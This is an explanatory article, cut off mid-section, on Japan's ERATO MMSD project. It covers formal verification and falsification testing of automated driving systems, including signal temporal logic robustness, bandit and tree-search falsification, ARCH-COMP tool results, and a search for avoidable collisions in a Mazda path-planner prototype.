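# Formal verification of automated driving in Japan's ERATO MMSD project, and what carries over to open-ended AI

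## The project, its partners and the basic concepts

The Japanese research project ERATO Metamathematics for Systems Design (ERATO MMSD) studied the safety of computer-controlled machines, with automated driving as its main application. The computer scientist Ichiro Hasuo directed it at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo from October 2016 to March 2025. Its researchers worked in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system must do and for proving or testing that it does. Engineers already used these techniques on microprocessor designs, device drivers and Airbus flight control code. Hasuo's team wanted to extend them to cyber-physical systems, such as cars, in which software controls a physical process.

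An automated car is hard to verify formally because nobody has a complete mathematical description of one. The project therefore looked for kinds of assurance that do not depend on such a description. Developers of open-ended AI, meaning systems such as general-purpose agents whose tasks and surroundings are not fixed in advance, face a similar difficulty. The car is easier to handle because its task is narrow and its makers can restrict where and how fast it drives itself.

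### Funding, sites and partners

ERATO (Exploratory Research for Advanced Technology) is a programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funding body. Each project has one research director, a temporary team and up to 1.2 billion yen for direct costs. The main period of Hasuo's grant, number JPMJER1603 in JST's *HASUO Metamathematics for Systems Design*, ran to March 2022, and an additional period ran to March 2025. The MTSS Center, a research centre at NII, now continues the work.

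The project began with manufacturing in general. In NII Today's *Extending Formal Methods to Manufacturing* (2017), Hasuo argued that a car contains so many computers that we can regard it as a large piece of software, so the theories behind software quality should apply to it too. Hasuo promised at least five concrete improvements in industry and gave the modest example of cutting a software test from a day to half a day.

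Four groups shared the work, three of them based mainly at NII. Shin-ya Katsumata led the theory group, which had a branch at Kyoto University. Hasuo's group extended formal methods to physical systems, with Toshimitsu Ushio's site at Osaka University contributing control theory, the mathematics of steering physical processes. Fuyuki Ishikawa's group combined formal methods with machine learning and engineers' know-how. A further site at Kyushu University, led by Hayato Waki, worked on optimisation, according to NII (2020). The project had about 50 people in all, according to Hasuo's 2019 slides on the reliability of cyber-physical systems, *物理情報システムの信頼性保証*.

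Krzysztof Czarnecki led the remaining group, at the University of Waterloo in Canada. His team was building its own automated car, Autonomoose, and the Japanese researchers used it to try out their methods on a working system. According to the University of Waterloo's *New research agreement advances engineering of safe automotive software* (2018), the five-year agreement was worth $1.4 million. The collaboration shrank after April 2022, when the Tokyo team concentrated on driving safety and the Waterloo team moved towards the safety of AI-based perception. JST's reviewers noted this change in their second mid-term evaluation, *ERATO蓮尾メタ数理システムデザインプロジェクト中間評価②概要書*, where they also counted 325 papers and graded the project A+.

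Mazda and Mitsubishi Electric are the most important companies for the driving work. The team worked with Mazda on how a car can switch between a "normal" controller, which aims at comfort and performance, and a "safety" controller, as NII Today's *Mathematically Verifying the Safety of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes. Mitsubishi Electric helped write dangerous traffic scenarios in formal logic.

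### Metamathematics

Metamathematics is the mathematical study of proofs and theories. Hasuo's plan applied this idea to formal methods. Researchers usually extended one software technique, T, to handle one new concern, e, that a car brings with it, such as continuous motion or probability, and proved each extension correct separately. ERATO MMSD aimed at a general theory of the step from T and e to the extended technique T(e), so that one correctness argument would cover many extensions. Early on, Kohei Suenaga and Hasuo added a constant dt, for an infinitely short time, to a programming language and showed that proof rules for ordinary programs then also hold for continuous motion. Little of this is visible in the driving research. The reviewers in JST's first mid-term evaluation, *ERATO 蓮尾メタ数理システムデザインプロジェクト中間評価概要書*, found it hard to tell which results drew on metamathematics. According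 to *自動運転車の安全性の数学的証明に挑戦* (2024), a JST magazine feature on the attempt to prove automated cars safe, the driving work makes no direct use of category theory, the abstract branch of mathematics from which Hasuo started, although many specialists in it took part.

### The modelling problem

Formal verification starts from a mathematical model M of the system and a specification φ, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must do. It produces either a proof that M satisfies φ or a counterexample, which is a behaviour of M that violates φ. Modelling a computer program takes little extra work, because the programming language gives every line an exact meaning.

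A car has no such starting point, because its behaviour depends on the drivetrain and thousands of other parts, as well as the road, the surrounding traffic and the people in it. JST notes that the elements to define are practically countless, and that a model that included them would be too large to analyse. Some parts are black boxes to the carmaker because their suppliers do not disclose the design. Engineers can observe the inputs and outputs of these parts but have no model of their inner workings.

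There is also a mathematical limit on automatic verification. A car combines the step-by-step changes of software with the continuous motion of a physical body. For hybrid automata, a standard class of models of such combinations, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system ever reaches a given bad state. Researchers can still prove facts about particular systems.

Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, add a different difficulty. A neural network's parameters define it completely, and its makers can print every one, but they have no usable account of how millions of parameters together produce an output. They also have no exact definition of the right output, since nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. As a result, engineers who adjust a network to correct one misclassification may worsen its results on other objects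 (NII, 2023).

The original plan relied on white-box models, in which every detail of the system's structure is visible. According to JST's reviewers, the team added systems with uncertainty as a major theme because conventional verification could handle cyber-physical systems only to a limited extent.

### Logic from the top down

The project used logic in a way that JST describes as "top-down". It started with the safety goal and split it into smaller assumptions that people can more easily state, check or enforce. Conventional verification works from the bottom up, by proving facts about components and combining them into a safety claim about the whole, so the argument cannot be completed if a single important component has no model.

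The goal "no collision will occur" can serve as an example. NII Today divides it into two statements:

1. Every car follows a certain set of driving rules.
2. If every car follows those rules, no collision will occur.

Together the two statements imply the goal. The first is an assumption about real vehicles. Engineers can test whether a car keeps the rules, monitor it on the road, or add a device that takes over when the car is about to break them. The second is pure mathematics about positions, speeds and braking, and one can prove it without knowing what is inside any car. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), the method on which the project built its driving rules, has this two-part form.

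The division has practical appeal for regulators and insurers because the rules do not depend on the make of the car and, if cars covered by the proof collide, at least one of them must have broken a rule. The guarantee is conditional, so a reckless driver in another vehicle can still cause a crash. The proof also does not make the first statement true. If a camera misses a car ahead, the automated car can break a distance rule while appearing to comply in its own data. Part of the modelling problem therefore remains, concentrated in assumptions that engineers can examine one at a time.

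### Perception, planning and control

Where those assumptions come from depends on how an automated car works. Its software usually forms a pipeline with three stages:

- Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the scene, with the positions and speeds of nearby objects.
- Planning uses that description to choose a path and a speed for the next few seconds.
- Control converts the plan into commands to the steering, accelerator and brakes.

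The car then moves, the sensors deliver new data, and the cycle repeats. Learned components are used mainly in perception, where deep neural networks detect and classify pedestrians, signs and lanes. Planning and control more often use handwritten code, which can still be too complex to model. Developers can also use neural networks for planning and control, or train a single network to turn camera images into steering commands.

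An error at one stage of the pipeline affects the later stages. If the car ahead is 30 metres away but the perception system estimates 50, a planner that is correct for a 50-metre gap will brake too late. Any proof about the planner must therefore assume something about the accuracy of the planner's input data, which in most cars come from a learned component.

Designers also limit the conditions under which the system drives, such as the type of road, the weather and the speed. They call these conditions the operational design domain. In 2020, Honda's Legend became the first production car certified to drive itself on public roads under limited conditions. It takes over only in expressway congestion below 30 km/h. As manufacturers widen the domain, they have to assure safety in more situations.

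### Proofs, tests and statistical estimates

Engineers can use three methods to seek evidence that an automated car never comes within two metres of the car ahead, and each gives a different kind of result.

A test puts the car, or a simulation of it, into one situation. If the gap shrinks to 1.5 metres, the claim is false, and the engineers have a run they can study to find and repair the fault. Engineers often find such a failure more useful than a proof of correctness, whose value depends on understanding all its assumptions. A passed test is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the situation tested. JST points out that driving real cars through every situation would cost too much, and that nobody can tell in advance how many simulated scenarios would be enough.

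A statistical estimate of how often failures occur is based on many runs. Suppose that n independent runs, drawn at random from ordinary traffic, produce no failure. If the true probability of failure per run were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit for p of roughly 3/n at 95 percent confidence. Three thousand runs without failure thus support a failure rate below about one in a thousand, and a limit of one in a million takes three million runs. The estimate applies only to traffic like that in the sample and to the software version tested. It does not explain why the car is safe, and the sample may not include rare but deadly situations.

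A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, even when there are infinitely many, and it lays out the reasons step by step so that others can check them. It gives no assurance outside those assumptions, so a theorem that assumes the braking power of dry tarmac does not guarantee safety on ice. JST's *Accelerating social acceptance of self-driving technology* (2023) contrasts logical proof with accident statistics and simulation, and suggests that proof can be the "ultimate form of guarantee". That description is fair for the inference from driving rules to the absence of collisions, but engineers still need tests and statistics to establish whether a real car follows the rules.

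### Signal temporal logic and robustness

All three kinds of evidence need an exact statement of what the car must do. The project often wrote such statements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for how quantities such as speed must behave over time. The requirement "for 30 seconds the speed stays below 120" becomes

□[0,30] (v < 120)

Here v is the speed in km/h, and the box means "at every moment in the interval", which is 0 to 30 seconds. A diamond would mean "at some moment in the interval". Connectives such as "and", "or" and "not" combine small formulas into larger ones.

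A formula of this kind is either true or false of a given drive. Engineers often also want to know how close the drive came to the limit, and robustness is a number that measures this. For the condition v < 120, the robustness at one moment is the margin 120 − v. The box requires the condition to hold at every moment in the interval, so the robustness of the whole formula is the smallest margin in that interval. The table gives three short drives, with one reading every ten seconds. For simplicity, the readings stand for the whole signal.

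| Drive | Speeds at 0, 10, 20 and 30 s | Margins below 120 | Robustness | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 105, 110, 108 | 20, 15, 10, 12 | 10 | true |
| B | 100, 112, 119, 115 | 20, 8, 1, 5 | 1 | true |
| C | 100, 118, 126, 117 | 20, 2, −6, 3 | −6 | false |

A positive number means that the drive satisfies the formula, and a negative number means that it violates the formula. Zero can mean either. Drives A and B both satisfy the formula, so a true-or-false verdict would not distinguish them. But B passes by only 1 km/h, so the accelerator inputs that produced B are a better place to continue searching for failures than those that produced A.

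The other parts of the language follow the same pattern. "At some moment" takes the largest margin instead of the smallest, because one good moment is enough. "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. A computer can therefore calculate the robustness of a long formula from its parts, using only a recording of the drive and no model of the car.

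### The Hoare triple

The project started from Floyd-Hoare logic, a classic system for reasoning about programs. Its basic statement is the Hoare triple, {A} c {B}, where c is a program, A is a precondition and B is a postcondition. The triple means that if A holds when c starts, and c finishes, then B holds at the end.

A two-line program can illustrate this. Let v be a car's target speed in metres per second and d the gap in metres that it should keep:

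```
v := v − 10
d := 2 · v
```

The first line lowers the target speed by 10. The second sets the gap to the distance that the car covers in two seconds at the new speed. The following triple holds:

{10 ≤ v ≤ 30}  program  {0 ≤ d ≤ 40}

The proof works backwards. For d to lie between 0 and 40 after the second line, v must lie between 0 and 20 before it. For v to lie between 0 and 20 after the first line, it must lie between 10 and 30 at the start, which is the precondition. The proof covers every starting speed in that range, including the fractional speeds, which no list of tests could cover completely. If v starts at 35, the program sets the gap to 50 metres, but this does not contradict the triple, which applies only to starts that meet the precondition.

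The condition 0 ≤ v ≤ 20 is the postcondition of the first line and the precondition of the second, so one can prove each line separately and then join the results. The same technique lets researchers divide a long driving manoeuvre into stages.

The original triple describes programs that change variables in discrete steps, but a car moves continuously. Its postcondition also applies only to the final state, so a car could hit another vehicle and still satisfy the postcondition by stopping at the right place on the hard shoulder. The project's proof system, differential Floyd-Hoare logic (dFHL), therefore adds differential equations for motion and a safety condition that must hold throughout.

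### Three lines of work

The driving research used these tools in three ways, and each deals differently with the parts of a car that nobody can model.

Falsification searches for failures while treating the car, or one part of it, as a black box. A computer chooses inputs, simulates the drive, calculates the robustness of a formula and uses the result to choose more dangerous inputs. The search can show that a system violates its specification, but if it finds no failure, one may still exist.

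Work on proved rules follows the top-down pattern. Researchers state driving rules, prove that cars that follow them avoid collisions, and then look for a way to make an actual car follow them. Mazda's two controllers are an example. They use the simplex architecture, in which a complex planner drives in normal conditions and a simpler controller that follows proved rules takes over when danger nears.

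Formal specification provides the exact statements that searches and proofs need. NII (2024) reports that Hasuo, Masaki Waga of Kyoto University and others mathematically formulated the hazardous scenarios in ISO 34502, an international standard for the safety assurance of automated driving systems. The standard describes these scenarios in words and diagrams for human readers. Once a scenario is written as a logical formula, a computer can check whether a recorded or simulated drive contains it.

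## Searching for inputs that break a driving specification

Falsification, the search for inputs that make a system violate its specification, takes less work than a proof because engineers only have to run the system or a simulation of it. Hasuo explained its appeal in a set of 2019 slides, *Formal Methods for Cyber-Physical Systems, at Work*. Methods that require a complete model bring no benefit until somebody has paid to build it. That expense can make sense for aircraft and spacecraft, where a failure costs even more, but for the car industry Hasuo wanted "down-scalable" methods, which would still give half the assurance to a company that could put in only half the effort.

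### The falsification problem

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) define the problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. A model M turns an input signal u into an output signal M(u), and a specification φ is written in signal temporal logic (STL). The task is to find a u for which M(u) violates φ. For a car, u might be the positions of the throttle and brake pedals over 30 seconds, and M(u) the resulting speed, engine speed and gear.

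The definition requires only that M always give the same output for the same input, and that its output up to any moment not depend on later input. M can therefore be a black box, as long as the carmaker can run it.

A pedal can move in infinitely many ways in 30 seconds, so falsification tools restrict the shape of the input. They commonly divide the time into equal intervals and hold each pedal in one position during each interval. With two pedals and five intervals of six seconds, ten numbers describe the whole input. Trying every combination is still infeasible, because even ten possible values for each number would give ten billion drives to simulate.

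### Hill climbing on robustness

Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas opened the way to a cleverer search in 2009 by using robustness, the number that is positive when a signal satisfies a formula and negative when it violates it. The search for a violation then becomes a search for a low number, which is a standard optimisation problem. The basic loop runs as follows:

1. Choose a budget, such as 1,000 simulations.
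2. Propose an input signal. After the first round, an optimisation algorithm does this on the basis of all earlier inputs and their robustness values.
3. Simulate the system with this input.
4. Compute the robustness of the specification on the output.
5. If the robustness is below zero, stop and return the input. If the budget is spent, stop and report that the search found nothing. Otherwise go back to step 2.

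Researchers call this hill climbing, although here the algorithm seeks lower robustness. If the requirement is that the speed stays below 120 km/h for 30 seconds, and half throttle produces a top speed of 80, the robustness is 40. A little more throttle in the second interval raises the top speed to 85 and lowers the robustness to 35, so the algorithm keeps adding throttle until the car eventually passes 120.

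The optimisation algorithms are partly random, so two searches with the same budget can end differently. Zhang and Hasuo's group mostly used CMA-ES, which keeps a population of about ten candidate inputs and shifts it towards regions where robustness is lower. Established tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo include these algorithms and work directly with Simulink, the block-diagram software in which many engineers build simulation models.

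### The scale problem

Robustness guides the search well when a formula concerns one quantity. It can fail when a formula combines two. Consider the requirement that whenever the engine turns faster than 4000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the car travels faster than 20 km/h:

□[0,30] ((rpm > 4000) → (speed > 20))

"If p, then q" has the same meaning as "not p, or q". At every moment, therefore, either the engine must turn at 4000 rpm or less or the car must exceed 20 km/h. In the calculation of robustness, "or" becomes a maximum and "at every moment" becomes a minimum, so the robustness of the formula is the minimum over time of

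max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20)

When the engine turns at 3000 rpm and the car travels at 25 km/h, this is max(1000, 5), which is 1000. If another input lowers the speed to 15 km/h and leaves the engine speed unchanged, the robustness is max(1000, −5), which is still 1000. The second input is closer to a violation because one of the two alternatives has become false, but the larger number masks this change, so the algorithm does not favor the second input.

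The outcome even depends on the unit of measurement. At 3000 rpm, the engine's margin below the 4000 rpm limit is 1000. The same margin is 60,000 in revolutions per hour and 1 in thousands of revolutions per minute.

| Unit of engine speed | Margin of the engine | Robustness at 25 km/h | Robustness at 15 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| thousands of revolutions per minute | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| revolutions per minute | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
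| revolutions per hour | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The fall in speed changes the robustness only in the first row. With revolutions per minute, a speed margin of 5 affects the robustness only when the engine is within 5 rpm of its limit, and with revolutions per hour, only when it is within about 0.08 rpm. A search may therefore succeed with one unit and fail with another, even though the car and the requirement are the same in all three rows.

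Engineers cannot easily avoid such formulas because, according to Zhang and colleagues, most specifications in industry have the form "whenever a trigger occurs, a countermeasure follows", which always contains an "or". Other researchers had replaced the maximum and minimum with addition and multiplication, but a large number can still mask a small one.

### Choosing which half of the formula to attack

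The 2019 remedy avoids comparing the two margins. It is based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Every play on a machine that has paid well so far is a lost chance to find out whether another is better. Mathematicians have developed good strategies for dividing the plays among the machines.

In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the two halves of the formula are the slot machines. A play consists of a round of hill climbing on one half alone, and the reward measures how well the hill climbing is going. They call this reward the hill-climbing gain:

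gain = (max-rb − last-rb) / max-rb

Here max-rb is the highest robustness found so far for this half of the formula, and last-rb is the most recent. A half that the algorithm has not yet tried has a gain of zero. If hill climbing has reduced the engine's margin from 1000 to 900 and the speed margin from 20 to 8, the gains are 0.1 and 0.6, so speed looks like the better target, although the engine's margin fell by more in absolute terms. The gain does not depend on the unit, because switching from revolutions per minute to revolutions per hour multiplies both the top and the bottom of the engine's fraction by 60.

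In round k, a strategy known as UCB1 adds a bonus to each half's gain and attacks the half with the higher total. The bonus is c·√(2 ln(k − 1)/N), where N is the number of times the algorithm has attacked that half and c is a constant that the engineer sets. A half with few attempts has a large bonus, so the algorithm returns to it from time to time. A simpler strategy, ε-greedy, attacks the half with the higher gain except in a small, random fraction of rounds.

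For a formula with "and", nothing more is necessary, because a violation of either half violates the whole. With "or", both halves must be false at the same moment. When the algorithm tries to break "speed > 20" in the example, it therefore computes the robustness only over the moments when the engine exceeds 4000 rpm, so a negative value proves a violation of the whole requirement. The approach assumes that each half is fairly easy to break separately. If the engine never exceeds 4000 rpm in any trial, the algorithm has no robustness values to guide its search.

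Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three benchmark models: a car with an automatic transmission, an engine's fuel controller, and a magnet that a neural network keeps suspended. They took 11 requirements, varied the constants to obtain 60 versions of different difficulty, and ran 30 searches on each. They also ran Breach with the same optimisation algorithm. The UCB1 version had a higher average success rate than Breach on all 11 requirements. The difference was largest for the requirement that the car stays below a speed limit and the engine below 4780 rpm, where Breach averaged 14.1 successes in 30 and the UCB1 version averaged 28.2. On one requirement for the fuel controller, the averages were only 14.4 for Breach and 16.4 for the UCB1 version, and the ε-greedy version did worse than Breach.

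They then tested the effect of units by multiplying one output of a model, and the matching constant in the formula, by a power of ten. For the requirement on speed and engine speed, the table gives the number of successes in 30 searches, averaged over the five highest speed limits.

| Factor applied to speed | Breach | Bandit with UCB1 | Bandit with ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 27.8 |
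| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 | 28.4 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 | 28.6 |

With a factor of 10, Breach almost never succeeded. An engineer might choose this factor to fix the scale problem by hand, because it turns the speed limit of 135 km/h into 1350, closer to the engine's limit of 4780 rpm. But "and" takes the smaller of the two margins, and after the change that was often the engine's, so Breach tried to push the engine past 4780 rpm, which is impossible in this model. With a factor of 0.01 the speed margin is always tiny, so Breach presumably worked on the breakable half by luck. An engineer who does not yet know which half can be broken cannot choose the right factor in advance, whereas the bandit algorithm finds out which half it is from the gains.

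This version of the method handles formulas with only two parts. In 2021 Zhang, Hasuo and four others published ForeSee, a tool that searches through the parts of larger formulas in a similar way.

### Searching coarse regions first

Hill climbing can also get stuck when the units cause no trouble. Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, illustrate this with a requirement that they designed to defeat it:

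□[0,29] (speed < 100) ∨ □[29,30] (speed > 65)

To violate the specification, the car must reach 100 km/h within the first 29 seconds and then drop to 65 or below in the last second, so the input has to combine hard acceleration with hard braking. If the car instead settles at a steady speed v, the robustness is max(100 − v, v − 65), which is lowest at 82.5 km/h, where both margins are 17.5. From there, driving faster early or braking harder at the end does not lower the robustness unless the car does both, because either change alone leaves the other margin at 17.5.

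The 2018 method adds an upper layer that first decides roughly what kind of drive to try. It divides the throttle's range into three parts and the brake's into five, which makes 15 regions, and it picks one region for each of the five time intervals. "High throttle and little brake for the first six seconds" would be one such choice. All possible sequences of choices form a tree with 813,616 nodes. The method explores this tree with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that became famous through computer programs for the board game Go. Each round has four steps:

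1. Start at the root and walk down through the regions explored so far. The UCB rule guides each step, so regions with low robustness and regions with few visits both have a chance.
2. Add one new region at the end of the path.
3. Run hill climbing for 5 to 15 seconds. The inputs must stay within the chosen regions for the intervals already decided and can take any value in the remaining ones.
4. Record the lowest robustness at the new node and update the nodes above it, each of which keeps the lowest value among its children.

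After 20 to 40 rounds, the search starts a longer hill climb, of up to 300 seconds, in the most promising sequence of regions. It often finds a violation before reaching this stage.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with Breach and with purely random inputs. They ran ten trials for each of three optimisation algorithms: CMA-ES, a variant of the Nelder-Mead method, and simulated annealing. The table shows the number of successful trials for four of their eight requirements, with the algorithms in that order.

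| Requirement | Random inputs | Breach | Basic two-layered method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| No acceleration to 100 followed by braking to 65 | 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 7, 7, 8 |
| No sudden drop in engine speed from above 4770 to below 600 rpm | 0 | 3, 0, 3 | 9, 7, 7 |
| No lasting deviation in the mixture of air and fuel | 10 | 3, 0, 6 | 7, 2, 8 |

The extra layer helped most on the two requirements that need a particular sequence of actions, but it took longer. With CMA-ES, successful searches for the acceleration and braking fault took 787 seconds on average, compared with 209 for Breach. On the fuel mixture, random inputs beat every guided search, so using robustness as a guide led the algorithms away from failures that were easy to find by chance.

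Ten trials per entry is a small sample, and the results depend on each algorithm's settings. In a separate test on the acceleration and braking requirement, simulated annealing succeeded once in ten trials when the constant that rewards exploration was 0.02, and nine times when it was 0.5. For each algorithm, Zhang and colleagues chose settings that worked well across all the requirements. An engineer with a new system would first have to find settings that work for it.

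### Falsification tools in 2025 and 2026

Several research groups compare their tools every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for software that tests or verifies hybrid systems. Its benchmarks include the transmission and fuel models from the Japanese experiments, five cars following one another, a pacemaker and a collision avoidance system for the F-16 fighter. These models are far smaller than the software of an automated car. Each tool makes ten attempts at each requirement, normally with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt.

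*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with seven tools, and *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes one with eight. Neither round had a winner. The participants ran their tools on their own machines, some tuned them separately for each requirement, and not every tool could handle every benchmark. ForeSee took part in both years, as did FalCAuN, a tool by Masaki Waga that learns a simplified state machine from simulations and then checks the state machine exhaustively.

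FReaK, from another group, shows that a learned approximation can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed. It fits a simple mathematical model to a few simulations, calculates the model's trajectory with the lowest robustness, and tries the corresponding input on the original system. If the input does not cause a failure, FReaK refits the model with the new data. One requirement is that the car with the automatic transmission stays below 120 km/h for 20 seconds. In the 2025 tests that let tools choose the shape of the input, FReaK broke this requirement in all ten attempts, with about five simulations on average. ForeSee succeeded in five attempts, with about 406 simulations, and random inputs never succeeded.

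Two new tools appeared in 2026. One of them, CRLFal, uses reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train a neural network to choose inputs step by step. The reward comes from CauMon, a monitor that Zhang, Hasuo and two others published in 2024. CauMon measures at each moment how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation, so the network receives feedback before the drive is over. CRLFal found inputs that violated the 120 km/h requirement in all ten attempts, using about 31 simulations on average.

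The other newcomer, GLLMPro, prompts a large language model for inputs, giving it the requirement, a description of the system's inputs and outputs, and the robustness of earlier attempts. In the benchmark variant with a fixed input format, GLLMPro with OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) broke the 120 km/h requirement on the first simulation in all ten attempts, while random inputs never broke it in ten attempts. However, the prompt kept the signal names, and a model trained on text about cars can infer what "throttle" and "brake" do. This is a sensible use of background knowledge, but it makes the comparison with tools that receive only numbers uneven. The advantage also disappeared on some benchmarks. For one requirement on the line of five cars, GLLMPro succeeded in seven of ten attempts and random inputs succeeded in all ten.

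### What a failed search means

Anyone can check a successful search by running one simulation with the input it found. The organisers of ARCH-COMP have done this independently since the round described in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, and the first checks uncovered several problems. In 2026 they could not confirm some of FalCAuN's results, because that tool checks the output only at separate points in time and can miss what happens between them. A confirmed input proves that the simulated system violates its specification, but the simulation may be wrong, so engineers must then find out whether the real car does the same.

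A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret. The system may be correct, but it is also possible that the search budget was too small, the robustness values led the algorithm in the wrong direction, or the input format excluded every input that causes a failure.

The format of the input alone can determine whether a search finds a fault. When Zhang and colleagues divided the 30 seconds into three intervals instead of five, all 30 searches for the acceleration and braking fault failed, ten with each of three optimisation algorithms. With five intervals and otherwise the same settings, 19 of 30 succeeded. An engineer who had tried only three intervals would have missed the fault.

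The choice of tool can matter just as much. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a neural network controls a steam condenser whose pressure must stay within a narrow band. Khandait and colleagues report that in 2025 FReaK found a violation in all ten attempts, using about 45 simulations on average, while every other tool with a result for this benchmark failed every time. In 2026 the benchmark was unchanged, but FReaK did not take part and none of the tools that tried the benchmark found a violation, so that year's results alone would make the controller look safe.

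If n independent random runs produce no failure, the probability of failure is below roughly 3/n at 95 percent confidence. This limit does not apply to hill climbing, where each input depends on the results of earlier ones. It does apply to random inputs, but only to the share of all possible inputs that cause a failure, which can differ greatly from the frequency of failures on the road. For the 120 km/h requirement, ten attempts with 1,500 random inputs each gave 15,000 simulations without a failure, which puts the share of failing inputs below about 0.02 percent. Yet a driver can easily break the requirement by holding the accelerator to the floor. Random inputs almost never reproduce this, because they would have to combine high throttle with little braking in every interval.

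Some researchers try to measure how thoroughly a search has covered the possible inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the explored part of their tree could serve as a measure of confidence, but they left the calculation to future work. Part-X, one of the algorithms in the ARCH-COMP tool Ψ-TaLiRo, divides the inputs into regions, estimates statistically how the robustness varies within each, and gives lower and upper limits for the share of failing inputs at 95 percent confidence.

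Part-X can give an upper limit of zero even when failing inputs exist. For one requirement on the gap between the last two cars in the line of five, it found no failure in ten attempts and gave an upper limit of zero. CRLFal and ForeSee each found failures in eight of ten attempts at the same requirement, according to Khandait and colleagues. For a requirement on gear changes, Part-X found a failure in every attempt and still gave an upper limit of zero. A set of failing inputs can be so small that its share rounds to zero, and the statistical estimate can miss such a set.

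Hasuo's hope of half the assurance for half the cost therefore fits finding faults better than demonstrating safety. A company that halves its budget will still find some faults, and each one is useful. If the search finds none, the most informative evidence is the tool's record on similar systems with known faults, with the same settings and input format.

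## Testing a carmaker's path planner for avoidable collisions

Falsification needs a specification. The obvious one for a car in traffic, that it never hits anything, can lead the search to collisions that give engineers nothing to fix. If another driver pulls out three metres ahead of a fast car, the car will crash however well its software works. Fuyuki Ishikawa, Paolo Arcaini and colleagues at NII faced this problem when they tested an industrial path planner, the planning stage of a car's driving software. They searched instead for collisions that the same planner would have avoided with different settings.

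The planner came from Mazda, according to *Automated Technique to Discover Automatically Simulation Configurations for Behaviors Hard to Test* (National Institute of Informatics, 2021) and *Targeting Requirements Violations of Autonomous Driving Systems by Dynamic Evolutionary Search* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Both describe it as a research prototype whose quality is unrelated to that of Mazda's products, so its crashes are not evidence about cars on sale. The ERATO grant supported the institute's researchers.

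### How the planner chooses a path

At every time step, the planner lists short paths from the front of the car to a grid of points ahead, scores each with a cost function, and takes the path with the lowest score. *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2019) describes this function, which accounts for safety, the car's physical limits, traffic rules and comfort. Engineers tune it by setting six weights. One multiplies the highest sideways acceleration along the path. The other five are fixed penalties for exceeding limits on sideways acceleration, speed, forward acceleration, braking and curvature.

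Suppose the car must either brake hard or swerve. Hard braking carries a penalty of 50. Swerving produces a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², which the planner multiplies by a weight of 10 to get a penalty of 40, so the car swerves. If an engineer lowers the braking penalty to 30, the car brakes instead. Changing the speeding penalty has no effect here, because neither path breaks the speed limit.

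Nobody has a complete definition of a correct path, so testers cannot simply mark the planner's choice as right or wrong. Laurent and colleagues point out that a car can drive badly without crashing, or crash despite making the best possible decision.

### What makes a collision avoidable

*Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini et al., 2020) proposes a definition of an avoidable collision that requires no expert judgement about driving. A scenario s consists of a road, the starting state of the subject vehicle (the automated car under test) and the movements of everything around it. If the planner crashes in s with its normal weights w, the collision is avoidable if the same planner gets through s without a crash using some other weights w′.

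A single successful run with w′ shows that a collision was avoidable, at least in the simulator. Failing to find such weights is only weak evidence that the collision was unavoidable, because the search may have missed them. Even if no such weights exist, a better planner that considers more paths might have avoided the collision.

The definition can also be too broad. With different weights, the car may reach a junction one second later, after the other vehicle has passed. The collision then counts as avoidable, even though the planner avoided it only by luck and the original weights may contain no fault.

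Other researchers measure avoidability differently. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) also asked what would have happened otherwise, and tested planners at intersections among simulated road users with varied driving styles. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety*, published by Nvidia, judges avoidability by whether an ideal automated vehicle could prevent the crash if it started to act two seconds beforehand. The method generated about 240 scenarios per hour with up to 80 accidents, and the ideal vehicle could have avoided more than 90 percent of those accidents. This share does not carry over to the NII experiments, because an ideal vehicle may avoid a crash that no setting of Mazda's planner would.

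*Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing studies often lack a principled way to tell avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, and proposes benchmarks that formally separate the two.

### Searching for the crash and the remedy together

Calò, Arcaini and colleagues compared two ways to find avoidable collisions. The sequential approach, based on current industrial practice, first searches for a collision and then for planner weights that prevent it. The combined approach searches for both at once. It found more avoidable collisions, and it found some even when the sequential approach found none. Because the first step of the sequential approach searches only for danger, it can end in a crash so severe that no planner weights prevent it.

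Both approaches use a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, prefers the better ones, and makes new candidates by mixing their numbers and changing some at random. In the combined approach, as Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, explain, each candidate consists of a scenario and a set of alternative weights. The algorithm compares the scenario under the original weights with the same scenario under the alternative ones, and pursues two objectives:

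- The original run should be much more dangerous than the alternative run.
- The alternative weights should differ as little as possible from the original ones.

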